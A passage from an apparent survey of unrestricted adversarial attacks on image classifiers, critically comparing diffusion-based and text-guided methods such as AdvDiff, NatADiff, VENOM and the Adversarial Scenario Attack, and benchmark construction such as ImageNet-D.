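2. At each step, estimate the noise once with the label $y$ and once without it. Combine the two as $(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$, which exaggerates whatever the label contributes. Denoise with the result, then add the push towards $\tilde y$.
3. Show the finished picture to the target classifier and keep it if the answer is $\tilde y$.
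4. Update the starting noise and return to step 2. After $N$ rounds, return the picture kept last.

On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues used five rounds of 200 steps, with $s = 0.7$ and $a = 0.5$. They found that the push has little effect in the early steps, when the classifier's input is mostly noise.

### The case against searching a GAN

During training, a GAN's generator only receives codes drawn from a normal distribution, so an attacker who moves a code along the classifier's gradient may produce one unlike any the generator was trained on. Dai and colleagues expect that the picture may then be distorted or show the wrong class, which they call a flipped label. They argue that a diffusion model avoids this because it spreads the change over many small steps and applies it to far more numbers than a GAN's code contains.

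In a test of the claim about labels on MNIST, twenty participants each looked at 50 digits from AdvDiff and 50 from the 2018 GAN search, and marked those whose label had flipped. They marked 102 out of 1,000 for AdvDiff and 425 out of 1,000 for the GAN. The GAN figure is far worse than in the original study, where crowd workers failed to confirm only about 13% of the pictures made against the certified classifiers. The re-run may have been weaker than the original, or people may find more flipped labels when asked to look for them. Pictures from the StyleGAN attack by Poursaeed and colleagues almost always kept their labels, which is another reason not to generalise from this result to all GANs.

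For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues relied on automatic measures, including the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares two sets of images by the mean and spread of the features that an Inception network computes for them, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. The attack raised the FID of a large GAN, BigGAN, from 19.3 to 25.4 and that of AdvDiff's generator from 12.3 to 16.2, an increase of just under a third in both cases. The two generators differ more in inception score, which is higher when an Inception classifier's predictions are confident and varied. It fell from 250.3 to 129.4 for the GAN but only from 385.5 to 343.8 for AdvDiff.

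However, a picture that fools the Inception classifier can lower this score even if it looks good, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that transfer affects the score heavily. In their own tests, 35.3% of the GAN's pictures fooled Inception-v3, against 14.9% of AdvDiff's. Part of AdvDiff's advantage in quality may therefore come from its weaker transfer.

AdvDiff fooled the network it was attacking with 99.8% of its pictures when that network was an ordinary ResNet-50, and with 92.4% when it was an adversarially trained one. The BigGAN search reached 96.8% and 81.5%, and AutoAttack, a strong combination of perturbation attacks, reached 95.1% and 56.2%. Nobody checked the labels of these ImageNet pictures.

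Transfer was poor, at 20.5% for ResNet-152 and 17.8% for ViT-B, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network like the ResNets. An untargeted version, which pushes away from the right class instead of towards a chosen wrong one, raised these rates to 52.0% and 36.0% but also raised the FID to 22.8.

### A small perturbation on a generated picture

AdvDiff's images scored 0.96 on structural similarity, where identical images score 1, while the BigGAN search's images scored 0.32. The reference for each comparison was presumably the image that the generator would have drawn without the attack. Dai and colleagues treat the high score as a sign of quality, but it also means that AdvDiff barely changed the image, which is odd for an unrestricted attack. In an appendix, they describe its changes as "imperceptible perturbations".

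Collins and colleagues used this to object to the whole approach. They generated images with and without steering towards the classifier's mistakes and found that the two hardly differ. In their view, the difference is simply a perturbation of the kind PGD adds to a photograph, so the classifier fails for the same reason, even though the attacker also generated the original image.

They explain that classifier guidance normally uses a special classifier trained on noisy pictures, which makes it somewhat robust. An ordinary classifier lacks this training, and an invisible change to almost any picture of a tiger can make it output "toilet paper". The diffusion model pulls the picture towards realistic images and the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest image with the wrong label, so a tiger with an invisible perturbation satisfies both.

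Collins and colleagues illustrate the claim with example images, but one of their defence tests gives it some numerical support. Because small perturbations are often fragile, the researchers averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of each picture. PGD's success rate fell from 99.4% to 14.5%. AdvDiff's guidance, with randomly chosen wrong classes, fell from 99.6% to 35.2%, so most of its successes were fragile too. However, the test doesn't reliably identify small perturbations, because AutoAttack makes only small perturbations and still succeeded 79.4% of the time.

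Under Song and colleagues' definitions, such a picture is still an unrestricted example, not a perturbation-based one, because the unperturbed version is not a test image. In practice, this distinction matters less than what the picture reveals about the classifier. A hidden perturbation shows again that the classifier is sensitive to tiny changes, but does not show which kinds of scene it misclassifies. Its one advantage for the attacker is that it leaves the picture's true label unchanged, whereas an attack that changes the content needs another way to preserve the label.

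### NatADiff's remedies

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to generate images with misleading cues like those in ImageNet-A. In one ImageNet-A photograph, ResNet-50 labels a snail as a cockroach, and the gradient for "cockroach" is concentrated on the snail and its dark, oval shadow. NatADiff uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from a written prompt.

**Estimating the clean picture.** The target classifier has never seen half-denoised pictures, so its gradients on them are unreliable. A noisy picture is a mixture, $x_t = \alpha(t)\,x_0 + \beta(t)\cdot\text{noise}$, and the diffusion model estimates the noise. Solving for $x_0$ gives

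$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \beta(t)\,\epsilon(x_t, y)}{\alpha(t)}.$$

NatADiff gives the classifier this estimate instead of $x_t$. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed code, so a decoder first turns the estimate into an image, and the gradient passes back through the decoder to the code.

The classifier scores several transformed copies of $\hat x_0$, and NatADiff computes the gradient from their average score. A pixel pattern that fools the classifier only in one exact position will tend to cancel out. Visible features of the wrong class should survive a crop or a small shift, so they contribute more to the average. NatADiff then scales the gradient to length 1 to give $g$.

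**Steering towards the overlap.** Averaging alone did not reliably produce the pictures that Collins and colleagues wanted. They suspected that it removes the nearest adversarial images but not those further away, towards which the gradient can drag a picture until it stops looking real. They therefore gave part of the work to the diffusion model. Let $v_y = \epsilon(x_t,y) - \epsilon(x_t)$ be the difference that the prompt "tiger" makes to the noise estimate, and $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ the difference that the prompt "toilet paper and tiger" makes. The estimate used for denoising is

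$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{y\cap\tilde y} - s\,\beta(t)\,g .$$

The number $\mu$ sets how much of the guidance comes from the joint prompt. With $\omega = \rho = 7.5$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the values used in the main experiments, the prompt for the true class gets a weight of 6 and the joint prompt 1.5. The last term is the classifier's contribution, which has a minus sign because the sampler subtracts the estimated noise.

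All this steering can make a picture unrealistic, so NatADiff uses a technique called time travel. Over a range of noise levels in the first half of the process, it takes a denoising step, adds the corresponding amount of noise back and repeats the step, five times in all, before moving on. This gives the diffusion model several chances to repair the picture while its overall composition can still change.

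If the classifier does not give the finished picture the wrong label, NatADiff tries again with a larger $s$, up to five attempts in total. One picture takes about 103 seconds, compared with 13.5 seconds for AdvDiff's guidance on the same hardware. The wrong class is either chosen at random or the one whose name is closest in meaning to the true class. NatADiff finds the closest name with the text encoder of CLIP, a vision-language model that places pictures and texts in a common space.

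### How well the pictures fool other classifiers

Collins and colleagues made 2,000 pictures per setting. The table gives the percentage that each classifier misclassified when the attack used ResNet-50's gradients. The FID columns give the pictures' distance from ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs and from ImageNet-A.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained ResNet | ViT-H | FID, ordinary photographs | FID, ImageNet-A |
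|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 5.3 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 10.5 | – | – |
| AdvDiff's guidance, random wrong class | 99.6 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 25.8 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, similar wrong class | 99.9 | 42.5 | 38.7 | 29.7 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 36.8 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 51.4 | 95.9 |

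Both methods almost always fooled ResNet-50, but NatADiff's pictures transferred far better to other classifiers. The adversarially trained ResNet misclassified nearly as many of them as the ordinary Inception-v3 did, and an adversarially trained Inception network did no better (58.9% and 66.8%). These adversarially trained networks had been trained to resist small perturbations, so the result fits the claim that NatADiff fools classifiers in some other way. ViT-H, the largest classifier in the comparison, was the hardest to fool. NatADiff's pictures also transferred better on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. With similar wrong classes, a transformer misclassified 35.7% of the NatADiff pictures made against a ResNet-50 and 16.8% of the AdvDiff ones.

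The row for photographs is not a fair baseline for generated pictures, because classifiers often misclassify Stable Diffusion's pictures even when nobody is attacking. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) found that ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 40% of unattacked pictures generated from ImageNet class names. Some names are ambiguous ("drake", "black widow"), and removing the problematic ones left 466 classes, on which accuracy was 72%.

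The baseline error rate for Collins and colleagues must have been below 60%, since most classifiers in their tests misread less than 60% of the attacked pictures. Their experiments with weaker guidance give a rough idea of the baseline. At the weakest setting, the attack mostly failed and ResNet-50 misread 38% of 50 pictures, yet the eight other classifiers still misread between 26% and 38%. In the main experiment, AdvDiff's guidance with random wrong classes produced error rates between 26% and 35% on those eight, so transfer may account for hardly any of these errors. NatADiff's error rates, between 37% and 60%, are mostly above the range from the weakest setting, but the attack adds fewer errors than a comparison with photographs suggests.

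The pictures made against ViT-H with random wrong classes fooled the other classifiers 66% to 74% of the time, but their FID to ordinary photographs rose to 88.0. Collins and colleagues attribute much of this apparent success to visible artefacts.

### Resemblance to natural errors

Collins and colleagues also claim that NatADiff's pictures resemble natural errors more closely than AdvDiff's do. This holds only for random wrong classes, where the FID to ImageNet-A fell from 92.4 to 77.3. With similar wrong classes the FID was 95.9, slightly higher than for AdvDiff's pictures and even for the ordinary photographs. Yet these pictures transferred best, so closeness to ImageNet-A cannot be what makes a picture transfer.

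Two attacks that alter photographs, DiffAttack and ACA, produced images just as close to ImageNet-A (distances of 76.8 and 77.9). Collins and colleagues suggest that this closeness comes from the source photographs, but their own figures do not support that explanation, because the source photographs are farther from ImageNet-A (94.7).

The ablations, which removed or varied one component at a time, show where the improvements come from. The results below are all for ResNet-50 and random wrong classes, and the success rate is an average over nine classifiers, including ResNet-50.

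| Version | Average success | FID, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff's guidance | 39.0% | 92.4 |
| NatADiff without the overlap prompt ($\mu = 0$) | 52.1% | 78.9 |
| NatADiff without averaging over transformations | 48.7% | 81.7 |
| Full NatADiff ($\mu = 0.2$) | 56.8% | 77.3 |

Without the overlap prompt, its main idea, NatADiff keeps about three quarters of its advantage over AdvDiff in success and most of its improvement in FID. Averaging over transformations matters more, but even without it the FID is far below AdvDiff's. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from timing. In this comparison, AdvDiff's guidance acted only during roughly the last fifth of denoising, when the composition is largely fixed, while NatADiff's started much earlier and was combined with time travel. The finding that guidance barely changes the picture may therefore partly reflect AdvDiff's late start.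 An experiment that varied only the starting point would settle this, but the published ablations don't include one.

The wording of the joint prompt had little effect. Across eight versions, such as "tiger behind toilet paper", average success stayed between 54.7% and 62.4%.

### Whether a blended picture has one label

A picture that mixes a tiger with toilet paper may not have a single true label. When Collins and colleagues increased $\mu$, some pictures showed both objects, and in others the wrong class had replaced the true one. The average success rate still rose, from 56.8% at $\mu = 0.2$ to 69.5% at $\mu = 0.5$, because a classifier that correctly names the second object counts as fooled. They chose $\mu = 0.2$ because they found no such pictures in the samples they inspected at that value, and because it gave the lowest FID to ImageNet-A.

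They then checked this choice with 22 participants, who looked at 60 random pictures made against ResNet-50, with both random and similar wrong classes. Participants judged that the pictures contained the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. If these figures hold in general, pictures that no longer show their true class can explain at most about nine percentage points of any success rate, far too little to account for the transfer results.

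The study does not show whether each picture has only one correct label, because Collins and colleagues do not list "both" among the possible answers. Someone who saw a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper would probably have answered "tiger", and the picture would have counted as a valid adversarial example even though "toilet paper" is also a fair answer. The test was also lenient, because participants were given the two candidate classes.

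The choice of classes also helps. Participants saw only 148 easily recognisable classes, because untrained people struggle with categories such as dog breeds. That is reasonable for a study with volunteers, but Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the version with similar wrong classes often confuses such closely related categories. If Stable Diffusion draws a dog somewhere between two breeds, an expert might choose the same label as the classifier.

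They also plotted ResNet-50's internal features for twelve pairs of classes and found that NatADiff's pictures clustered between real photographs of the two classes. These plots show how the fooled network represents the pictures, but they aren't evidence of what people see in them. A better check would be to ask people to list everything they see in each picture, then count only the pictures in which nobody mentions the wrong class.

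### Other attacks that start from noise

VENOM, the method of Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, goes in the opposite direction to NatADiff and tries to change the picture as little as possible. It also uses Stable Diffusion, and it adds the classifier's gradient $g_t$ to the compressed code $z$ through a running average:

$$v_t = m\,v_{t+1} + (1-m)\,g_t, \qquad z^*_{t-1} = z_{t-1} + s\,v_t .$$

The index $t$ counts down during denoising, so $v_{t+1}$ comes from the previous step. With $m = 0.5$, each new gradient counts for half, which smooths out sudden changes of direction. VENOM also stops the push when the partly denoised picture already fools the classifier, and resumes it only if later denoising makes the classifier correct again. After two failed attempts, the push stays on throughout.

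VENOM fooled ResNet-50 with 99.2% of its pictures. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured quality by comparing each set of attacked pictures with pictures drawn from the same noise without an attack. VENOM's FID was 14.5, against 34.3 for AdvDiff in their re-run, and most of the improvement came from the switch. Collins and colleagues would see this closeness to the unattacked picture as a symptom of a hidden perturbation. Each view suits its group's aim, because a small change helps keep the picture's label correct, while a larger one has a better chance of showing what kinds of content mislead a classifier.

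VENOM's pictures transferred less well than AdvDiff's, at 50.4% against 60.7% for Inception-v3. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues argue that the other methods' high transfer rates come from ruined pictures. They estimate that nearly half the pictures were invalid for two of these methods: AdvDiffuser, which inserts PGD steps into the denoising, and SD-NAE, which alters the numerical form of the text prompt. They conclude that only the success rate against the attacked network is reliable until people have removed the invalid pictures by hand. But ruined pictures can fool the attacked network too, so that rate needs the same filtering. It also needs a baseline, since ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of the unattacked pictures in their filtered classes.

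Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, made label preservation part of the search. Their generator, a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts image embeddings as well as text, receives a class name together with a CLIP embedding typical of that class. To get the embedding, they fit a normal distribution to the embeddings of real images of the class, draw samples from it and keep one that a small network expects the target classifier to get wrong. During denoising, the method then raises

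$$S = \ell(f(\hat x), y) + \lambda\, e(\hat x)^{\top} e(y),$$

where $\ell$ is the target classifier's loss on the estimated clean picture $\hat x$, $e$ stands for CLIP's embedding of a picture or a class name, and $\lambda = 0.0001$. The second term rewards pictures that CLIP matches to the class name. It has the same role as the auxiliary classifier in the 2018 GAN attack, and the same weakness, because CLIP can be wrong too.

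On ImageNet, ResNet-50 misclassified 71.5% of 20,000 such pictures. In the same comparison, it misclassified only 12.5% of AdvDiff's. Dai and colleagues, Collins and colleagues and Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues all measured about 99% for AdvDiff against the same architecture. Yu and colleagues say they used AdvDiff's own settings. AdvDiff is sensitive to its two scales, and it repeats a run up to five times and keeps a success, so small differences in implementation could matter a great deal. Whatever the cause, a gap this large means that the ranking in any one paper depends heavily on how the rival methods were run.

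### Relatives that alter a photograph

DiffAttack and ACA, both from 2023, also use a diffusion model but start from a given photograph. DiffAttack converts the photograph into the diffusion model's code, changes the code to mislead the classifier and requires the reconstructed picture to stay close to the original. ACA allows larger changes to the content. In the tests by Collins and colleagues, 92.5% of DiffAttack's pictures and 78.8% of ACA's fooled ResNet-50.

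ACA transferred the better of the two. It did about as well as NatADiff with random wrong classes on four transformer networks, and was 4 to 7 points behind on the other convolutional networks. Its results are also easier to interpret, because the source photographs have known labels and the classifiers misclassified only 3% to 11% of them before the attack. Almost all of ACA's success must therefore come from its changes to the photographs, although some of those changes may have altered what the picture shows.

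VENOM can also start from a photograph, and Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues ran both VENOM and AdvDiff this way. Both methods produced altered photographs that looked almost identical to the originals. The table shows how many pictures made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled two other networks.

| Attack and starting point | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff from noise | 60.7% | 42.5% |
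| AdvDiff from a photograph | 36.5% | 12.8% |
| VENOM from noise | 50.4% | 35.0% |
| VENOM from a photograph | 45.8% | 17.2% |

The transformer misclassified less than half as many pictures when the attack began with a real photograph rather than noise, though the comparison is rough because the two starting points involve different sets of classes. Many of the pictures made from noise that seemed to transfer were probably ones the transformer would have misclassified without any attack, or ones in which the intended object was no longer recognisable.

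## Images found by searching over written descriptions

The attacks in the previous section adjust numbers inside a diffusion model, usually along a classifier's gradient. Many image generators and editors also take written instructions, so an attacker can instead search over sentences such as "a jeep parked in the snow" for ones whose pictures the classifier gets wrong. Wording can't be changed continuously, so the attacker writes candidate sentences, generates a picture from each and checks the classifier's answers. This needs only black-box access.

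A written description that produces a misclassified image is also more informative than a latent code that does. It names something in the picture, such as snow, that may have caused the error, and anyone can try it on another photograph or classifier. Researchers have used such searches both to attack single photographs and to look for kinds of images that classifiers get wrong.

### One round of the Adversarial Scenario Attack

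Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over instructions for editing a given photograph. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack combines two existing models without further training. Gemma 4 E4B, a vision-language model, writes the instructions, and FLUX.2 klein, an image editor, carries them out. If $x_p$ is the picture that results from instruction $p$, and $y$ the class of the original photograph, the attack score is

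$$J(p) = \max_{c \ne y} F_c(x_p) - F_y(x_p),$$

where $F_c$ is the target classifier's confidence in class $c$. The score is positive when some wrong class gets more confidence than the right one. While it is still negative, it shows how close an edit came, so the attacker needs the classifier's confidences and not just its answers.

In each round Gemma proposes one change of background, one of weather or atmosphere, and one of the object's material or colour. The attack tells it to avoid replacing the object, asking for another class or requesting unnatural damage to the picture. Here is how a first round might go for a photograph of a jeep, with invented scores:

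1. Gemma sees the photograph, the label "jeep" and an empty record of earlier attempts. It proposes a snowy mountain road, thick fog and matt white paint.
2. The editor makes the three pictures, and the classifier's confidences give scores of −0.10 for the road, −0.45 for the fog and −0.30 for the paint. The classifier still answers "jeep" each time, but the road came closest and wins the round.
3. A greedy step now tries to improve on the winner. It adds the next best change, "snowy mountain road and matt white paint", and the score rises to −0.02, so the attack keeps the combination. Adding the fog lowers the score to −0.08, so the attack drops the fog.
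4. The winner, the losers and their scores enter the record. In the next round Gemma writes a more specific version of the winning background and avoids what the losers had in common. The combination stays in the pool as a fourth candidate.

This round uses five queries, and the attack is limited to 100 per photograph. A combination never includes two changes of the same type, so a new background replaces the old one.

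When a picture fools the classifier, Gemma compares it with the original and checks whether the main object is still the same, whether the result fits the instruction and whether the editor has changed anything else. If Gemma rejects the picture, it adds a sentence of criticism to the record and the search continues.

The attack is a borderline case for this subject because it needs an original photograph. But it does not limit the size of the change, and a new background can alter most of the pixels. Under the 2018 definitions of Song, Kushman and colleagues, most of its successes would count only as unrestricted adversarial examples, if people still see the original class.

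### Success rates and the missing label check

Song, Go and Jung tested the attack on a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The table compares it with MCGAttack, which makes small perturbations using other classifiers trained in advance.

| Target classifier | Scenario attack | Average queries | MCGAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
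| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.8% |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

The query averages include only successful attacks. An attack took about 26 seconds per photograph on one Nvidia B200 processor, while the four rival methods took between 132 and 1,052 seconds. The comparison with MCGAttack is uneven, because a method that may replace the whole background has far more possible images to choose from than one that must keep its changes small.

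The two adversarially trained networks were the easiest to fool, and their training gave them no visible protection against a change of scene. But both are old designs and may have been the weakest classifiers in the test. The main text includes no error rates for the unedited photographs. Rates such as 87.22% for ConvNeXt can't come from exactly 1,000 attempts, which suggests that the team left out photographs that a classifier already got wrong.

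A bigger gap is that the main text describes no check of the labels by people, and Gemma both writes the instructions and approves the pictures. The search stops at the first picture that the classifier gets wrong and Gemma accepts, so it will tend to collect Gemma's mistakes as well as the classifier's, especially when the classifier takes many attempts to fool. Edits to an object's material seem especially risky because they change the object itself.

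The study has one rule to guard against false successes. An attempt counts as a failure if the instruction names another ImageNet class and the classifier answers with that class. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the instructions named such a class. The rule doesn't cover extra objects that the editor adds without being asked. The study also used the features of another network, DINOv2, to measure how closely the edited pictures resemble the originals. The edited pictures scored 0.78 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.53 for ACA, but a picture can resemble its original and still no longer show an object of the original class.

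The pictures transferred fairly well. Ten other classifiers each misclassified between 37% and 62% of the pictures made against Swin. ACA, which used Swin's gradients and changed the photographs more, did slightly better on most of the ten.

### The same instruction on other photographs

An instruction that exposes a blind spot in a classifier should work on more than one photograph. Song, Go and Jung therefore applied the successful instructions, unchanged, to 21,500 other ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 430 classes. The average error across eleven classifiers after editing was 42% to 44%, depending on which classifier the search had originally attacked.

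Classifiers also get ordinary photographs wrong, so the edits don't cause all of this error. The main text doesn't give the error on the unedited photographs. As a rough substitute, the next table compares the errors after editing with errors on ImageNet. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) reports ImageNet accuracies of 76% for its own ResNet-50 and 80% for a ViT-B/16, or errors of 24% and 20%. The "unguided" edits come from a simpler version of the attack that omits the three types of change, the feedback from winners and losers, and the greedy step.

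| Classifier | Ordinary photographs (approximate) | Unguided edits | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24% | 29–34% | 47–50% |
| ViT-B | 20% | 24–29% | 39–41% |
| Average of eleven classifiers | – | 27–31% | 42–44% |

On these figures, the instructions roughly double the error, so about half of the errors after the full attack would have occurred anyway. The effect is much smaller than one would expect from the 94% for single photographs.

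The unguided edits are not a neutral baseline, because their instructions had also fooled a classifier once. The scoring also affects the comparison. A class for which the search found no instruction counts as 50 failures, even though the classifier would have got some of those photographs wrong without any edit. This lowers all the rates, most of all for the version that most often finds no instruction. Some of the gap between 31% and 43% may therefore come from the number of classes covered rather than from better instructions.

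An instruction's success depends heavily on the photograph it was written for. The attack fooled Swin on 89.3% of the photographs for which it wrote instructions. With the same instructions applied to other photographs of the same classes, Swin misclassified only 36.7%, including those it would have misclassified without them.

The choice of classifier to attack in the search also makes little difference. Instructions found against Swin gave ConvNeXt an error of 33.8%, compared with 34.6% for those found against ConvNeXt itself. ResNet-50 had an error of about 50% in both cases. These instructions seem to make photographs harder to classify in general, so weaker classifiers fail more often, whereas the GAN pictures of 2018 mostly fooled the one network they were made for. Some edits may also make the object hard for people to recognise, and the main text mentions no check on the 21,500 pictures.

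### A fixed sentence and a searched latent code

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a written description to state what the image must show. The attack searches the diffusion model's latent code, using gradients from a classifier the attacker can inspect, and relies on the resulting images also fooling other classifiers.

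This attack takes up to four large denoising steps from a half-denoised picture to estimate the finished one, then computes the gradient at that estimate. The estimate is better than NatADiff's, which is made in a single jump. With gradients from a vision transformer, the added steps raised the average success rate over six classifiers from 43.3% to 60.1%.

The scoring deals with two problems that affected the diffusion attacks in the previous section. In the harder of two tests, the instruction has the form "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", and the attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer isn't any kind of boat. Taking a great white shark for a tiger shark would not count. The generator must also produce an unattacked twin of every picture. The success rate is then

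$$\frac{\text{twin classified correctly and attacked picture misclassified}}{\text{twin classified correctly}},$$

which leaves out the generated pictures that a classifier would have got wrong without an attack. With gradients from ResNet-50, the average rate was 62.0% on ordinary ImageNet labels and 47.9% on the broader ones. VENOM reached 34.4% and 34.9% in the same comparison, and AdvDiff only 4.9% and 1.8%. All of these averages include the network that supplied the gradients.

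The twin also replaces the human label check, since the attacked picture must stay close to one that shows the right object. The objection that Collins and colleagues made to AdvDiff could therefore apply here too. Some of the attacks may be only faint perturbations, since the twins differed by only about 0.03 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is zero for identical pictures. Hu and colleagues point to visible changes such as fog around a castle, but they don't say how common these are.

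They also applied the method to a generator of 3D objects, where ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 21.5% without the attack to 2.8% with it. The model already misclassified most of the objects, so the attack could cause few new errors.

### Captions that raise the error rate

A blind spot is a property of a kind of picture, so finding one requires error rates as well as single failures. Wiles and colleagues looked for descriptions $z$ such that

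$$P\big(f(x) \ne y \mid z, y\big) > P\big(f(x) \ne y \mid y\big).$$

The left side is the classifier's error on pictures of class $y$ that fit the description, and the right side is its error on all pictures of that class. They estimated both using Imagen, which generates pictures from text, and Flamingo, which describes pictures in words.

For flies, Imagen first made many pictures from the plain prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The program collected the ones that ResNet-50 misclassified, grouped similar ones and had Flamingo describe each group. Imagen then made new pictures from each description, and the program measured the new error rate. Finally, the program tested each sentence of a successful description alone and removed adjectives to find out which part caused the errors. The table shows some of the results.

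| Class | Added description | Wrong answer | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | on a flower | bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | in a net | chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Robin | flying | hummingbird | 0.0032% | 7.35% |
| Jeep | parked in the snow | snowplough | 0.30% | 17.9% |
| Lighthouse | on a small island at the horizon | submarine | 0.041% | 12.5% |
| Feather boa | white and fluffy | Maltese dog | 4.59% | 41.7% |

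The rates for flies and crayfish count only pictures where the classifier's three most likely answers did not include the right class. The other rows count pictures where its most likely answer was wrong.

Most of these errors occur because the classifier gives the surroundings too much weight, having learned that bees sit on flowers and that snowploughs stand in snow. The crayfish error is different because the net is in the picture, but the classifier has picked the wrong object as the main one. The feather boa error comes from colour and texture.

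The ratios make the effects look larger than they are. "In a net" makes the chain-link answer 3,721 times more likely, but the ratio is so large only because that answer was extremely rare before, and the classifier still gives it for only 2% of the pictures. Generator mistakes also matter at such low rates. Imagen drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is more than ResNet-50's total error on the plain pictures of flies (0.48%) or crayfish (0.93%). One picture, for a prompt about a saltshaker with a slice of lemon, showed the lemon but no saltshaker.

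Generated pictures were also much easier to classify than real ones. On ImageNet's own test photographs, the same classifier's error was 8% for flies and 18% for crayfish. ResNet-50 made far more errors on the unattacked pictures in the VENOM study. Differences in the generators and prompts may explain some of this. Wiles and colleagues added a broader category in brackets to their prompts, which helps with ambiguous class names, and they counted errors more leniently.

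Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search to check whether the failures recur in real photographs. ResNet-50 labelled none of 30 photographs of flies as bees, but it labelled two of 30 photographs of flies on flowers as bees. For crayfish, the number of photographs labelled as chain-link rose from none to four when they added "in net" to the search. They then tested 36 further descriptions on 100 photographs each, with five separately trained ResNet-50s. Six of the errors appeared in the photographs and became more common with the added description. For example, the share of robins labelled as hummingbirds rose from 1.1% to 10.3%, and the share of lighthouses labelled as submarines rose from 0.4% to 2.7%.

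The other 30 errors never appeared, with or without the description. Many are too rare to show up in 100 photographs, so their absence doesn't prove they were artefacts of the generator. The program downloaded these photographs automatically, so some apparent errors may be pictures of something else. The evidence for recurrence is good for a few blind spots, mostly ones with a plausible cause, and absent for the rest.

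The search can also miss a stronger cue. It found that with a green background, ResNet-50 was more likely to label a Persian cat as a snow leopard, at a rate of 0.0032%. When a person tried snow instead, the rate was five times as high. Imagen's biases also limit what the search can find. About 9% of Imagen's crayfish pictures contained a blue crayfish, though only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue.

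The same pipeline can produce test sets. Starting from captions of the photographs in ImageNet-A, it generated 12,332 pictures that fooled the ResNet-50. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of them, and large classifiers trained on more data failed on 39% to 53%. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) uses text alone to test classifiers built on CLIP.

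### ImageNet-D and its selection by shared failure

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 113 classes of everyday objects with every one of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, instead of searching for promising combinations. Stable Diffusion made the pictures from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather".

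Most of these pictures were easy to classify. A large CLIP model classified 94% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs. The team therefore kept only pictures that three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 all got wrong.

People then removed pictures that didn't show the requested object. Graduate students did a first round, and ten crowd workers per picture checked the result. The workers saw the name of the class and said whether they could recognise the object and whether it could serve as that object. Each task also included a clear example, a wrong object and two repeated pictures, to catch careless answers. The reported agreement was 91.09%. This check is more serious than any other in this section, though showing workers the class name makes it lenient.

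The final set, ImageNet-D, has 4,835 pictures. The team's models classified at least 111,000 others correctly, so ImageNet-D contains at most about 4% of the pictures the prompts produced. The table shows how often other models classified the ImageNet-D pictures correctly. The last three rows are vision-language models, which had an easier task.

| Model | Background | Texture | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
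| ResNet-101 | 12.4% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 7.7% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.6% | 22.9% | 29.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 71.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.3% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 68.8% | 46.7% | 54.1% |

These accuracies show that the failures transfer, but they don't measure how often models fail on unusual scenes, because the selection removed nearly all the pictures that the four models got right. Real photographs selected in the same way give a similar result. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.1% on ImageNet photographs that all four selecting models had misclassified, compared with 21.9% on ImageNet-D as a whole. The low scores are therefore due in large part to the selection and can occur without anything peculiar to generated pictures.

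Many of the wrong labels fit the object's surroundings, as in the results of Wiles and colleagues. CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks and a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. The ImageNet photographs that CLIP rated most similar to such pictures had a similar background or showed an object that often appears in that setting. Changes to an object's surface produced other errors, such as a freckled spatula labelled as a measuring cup.

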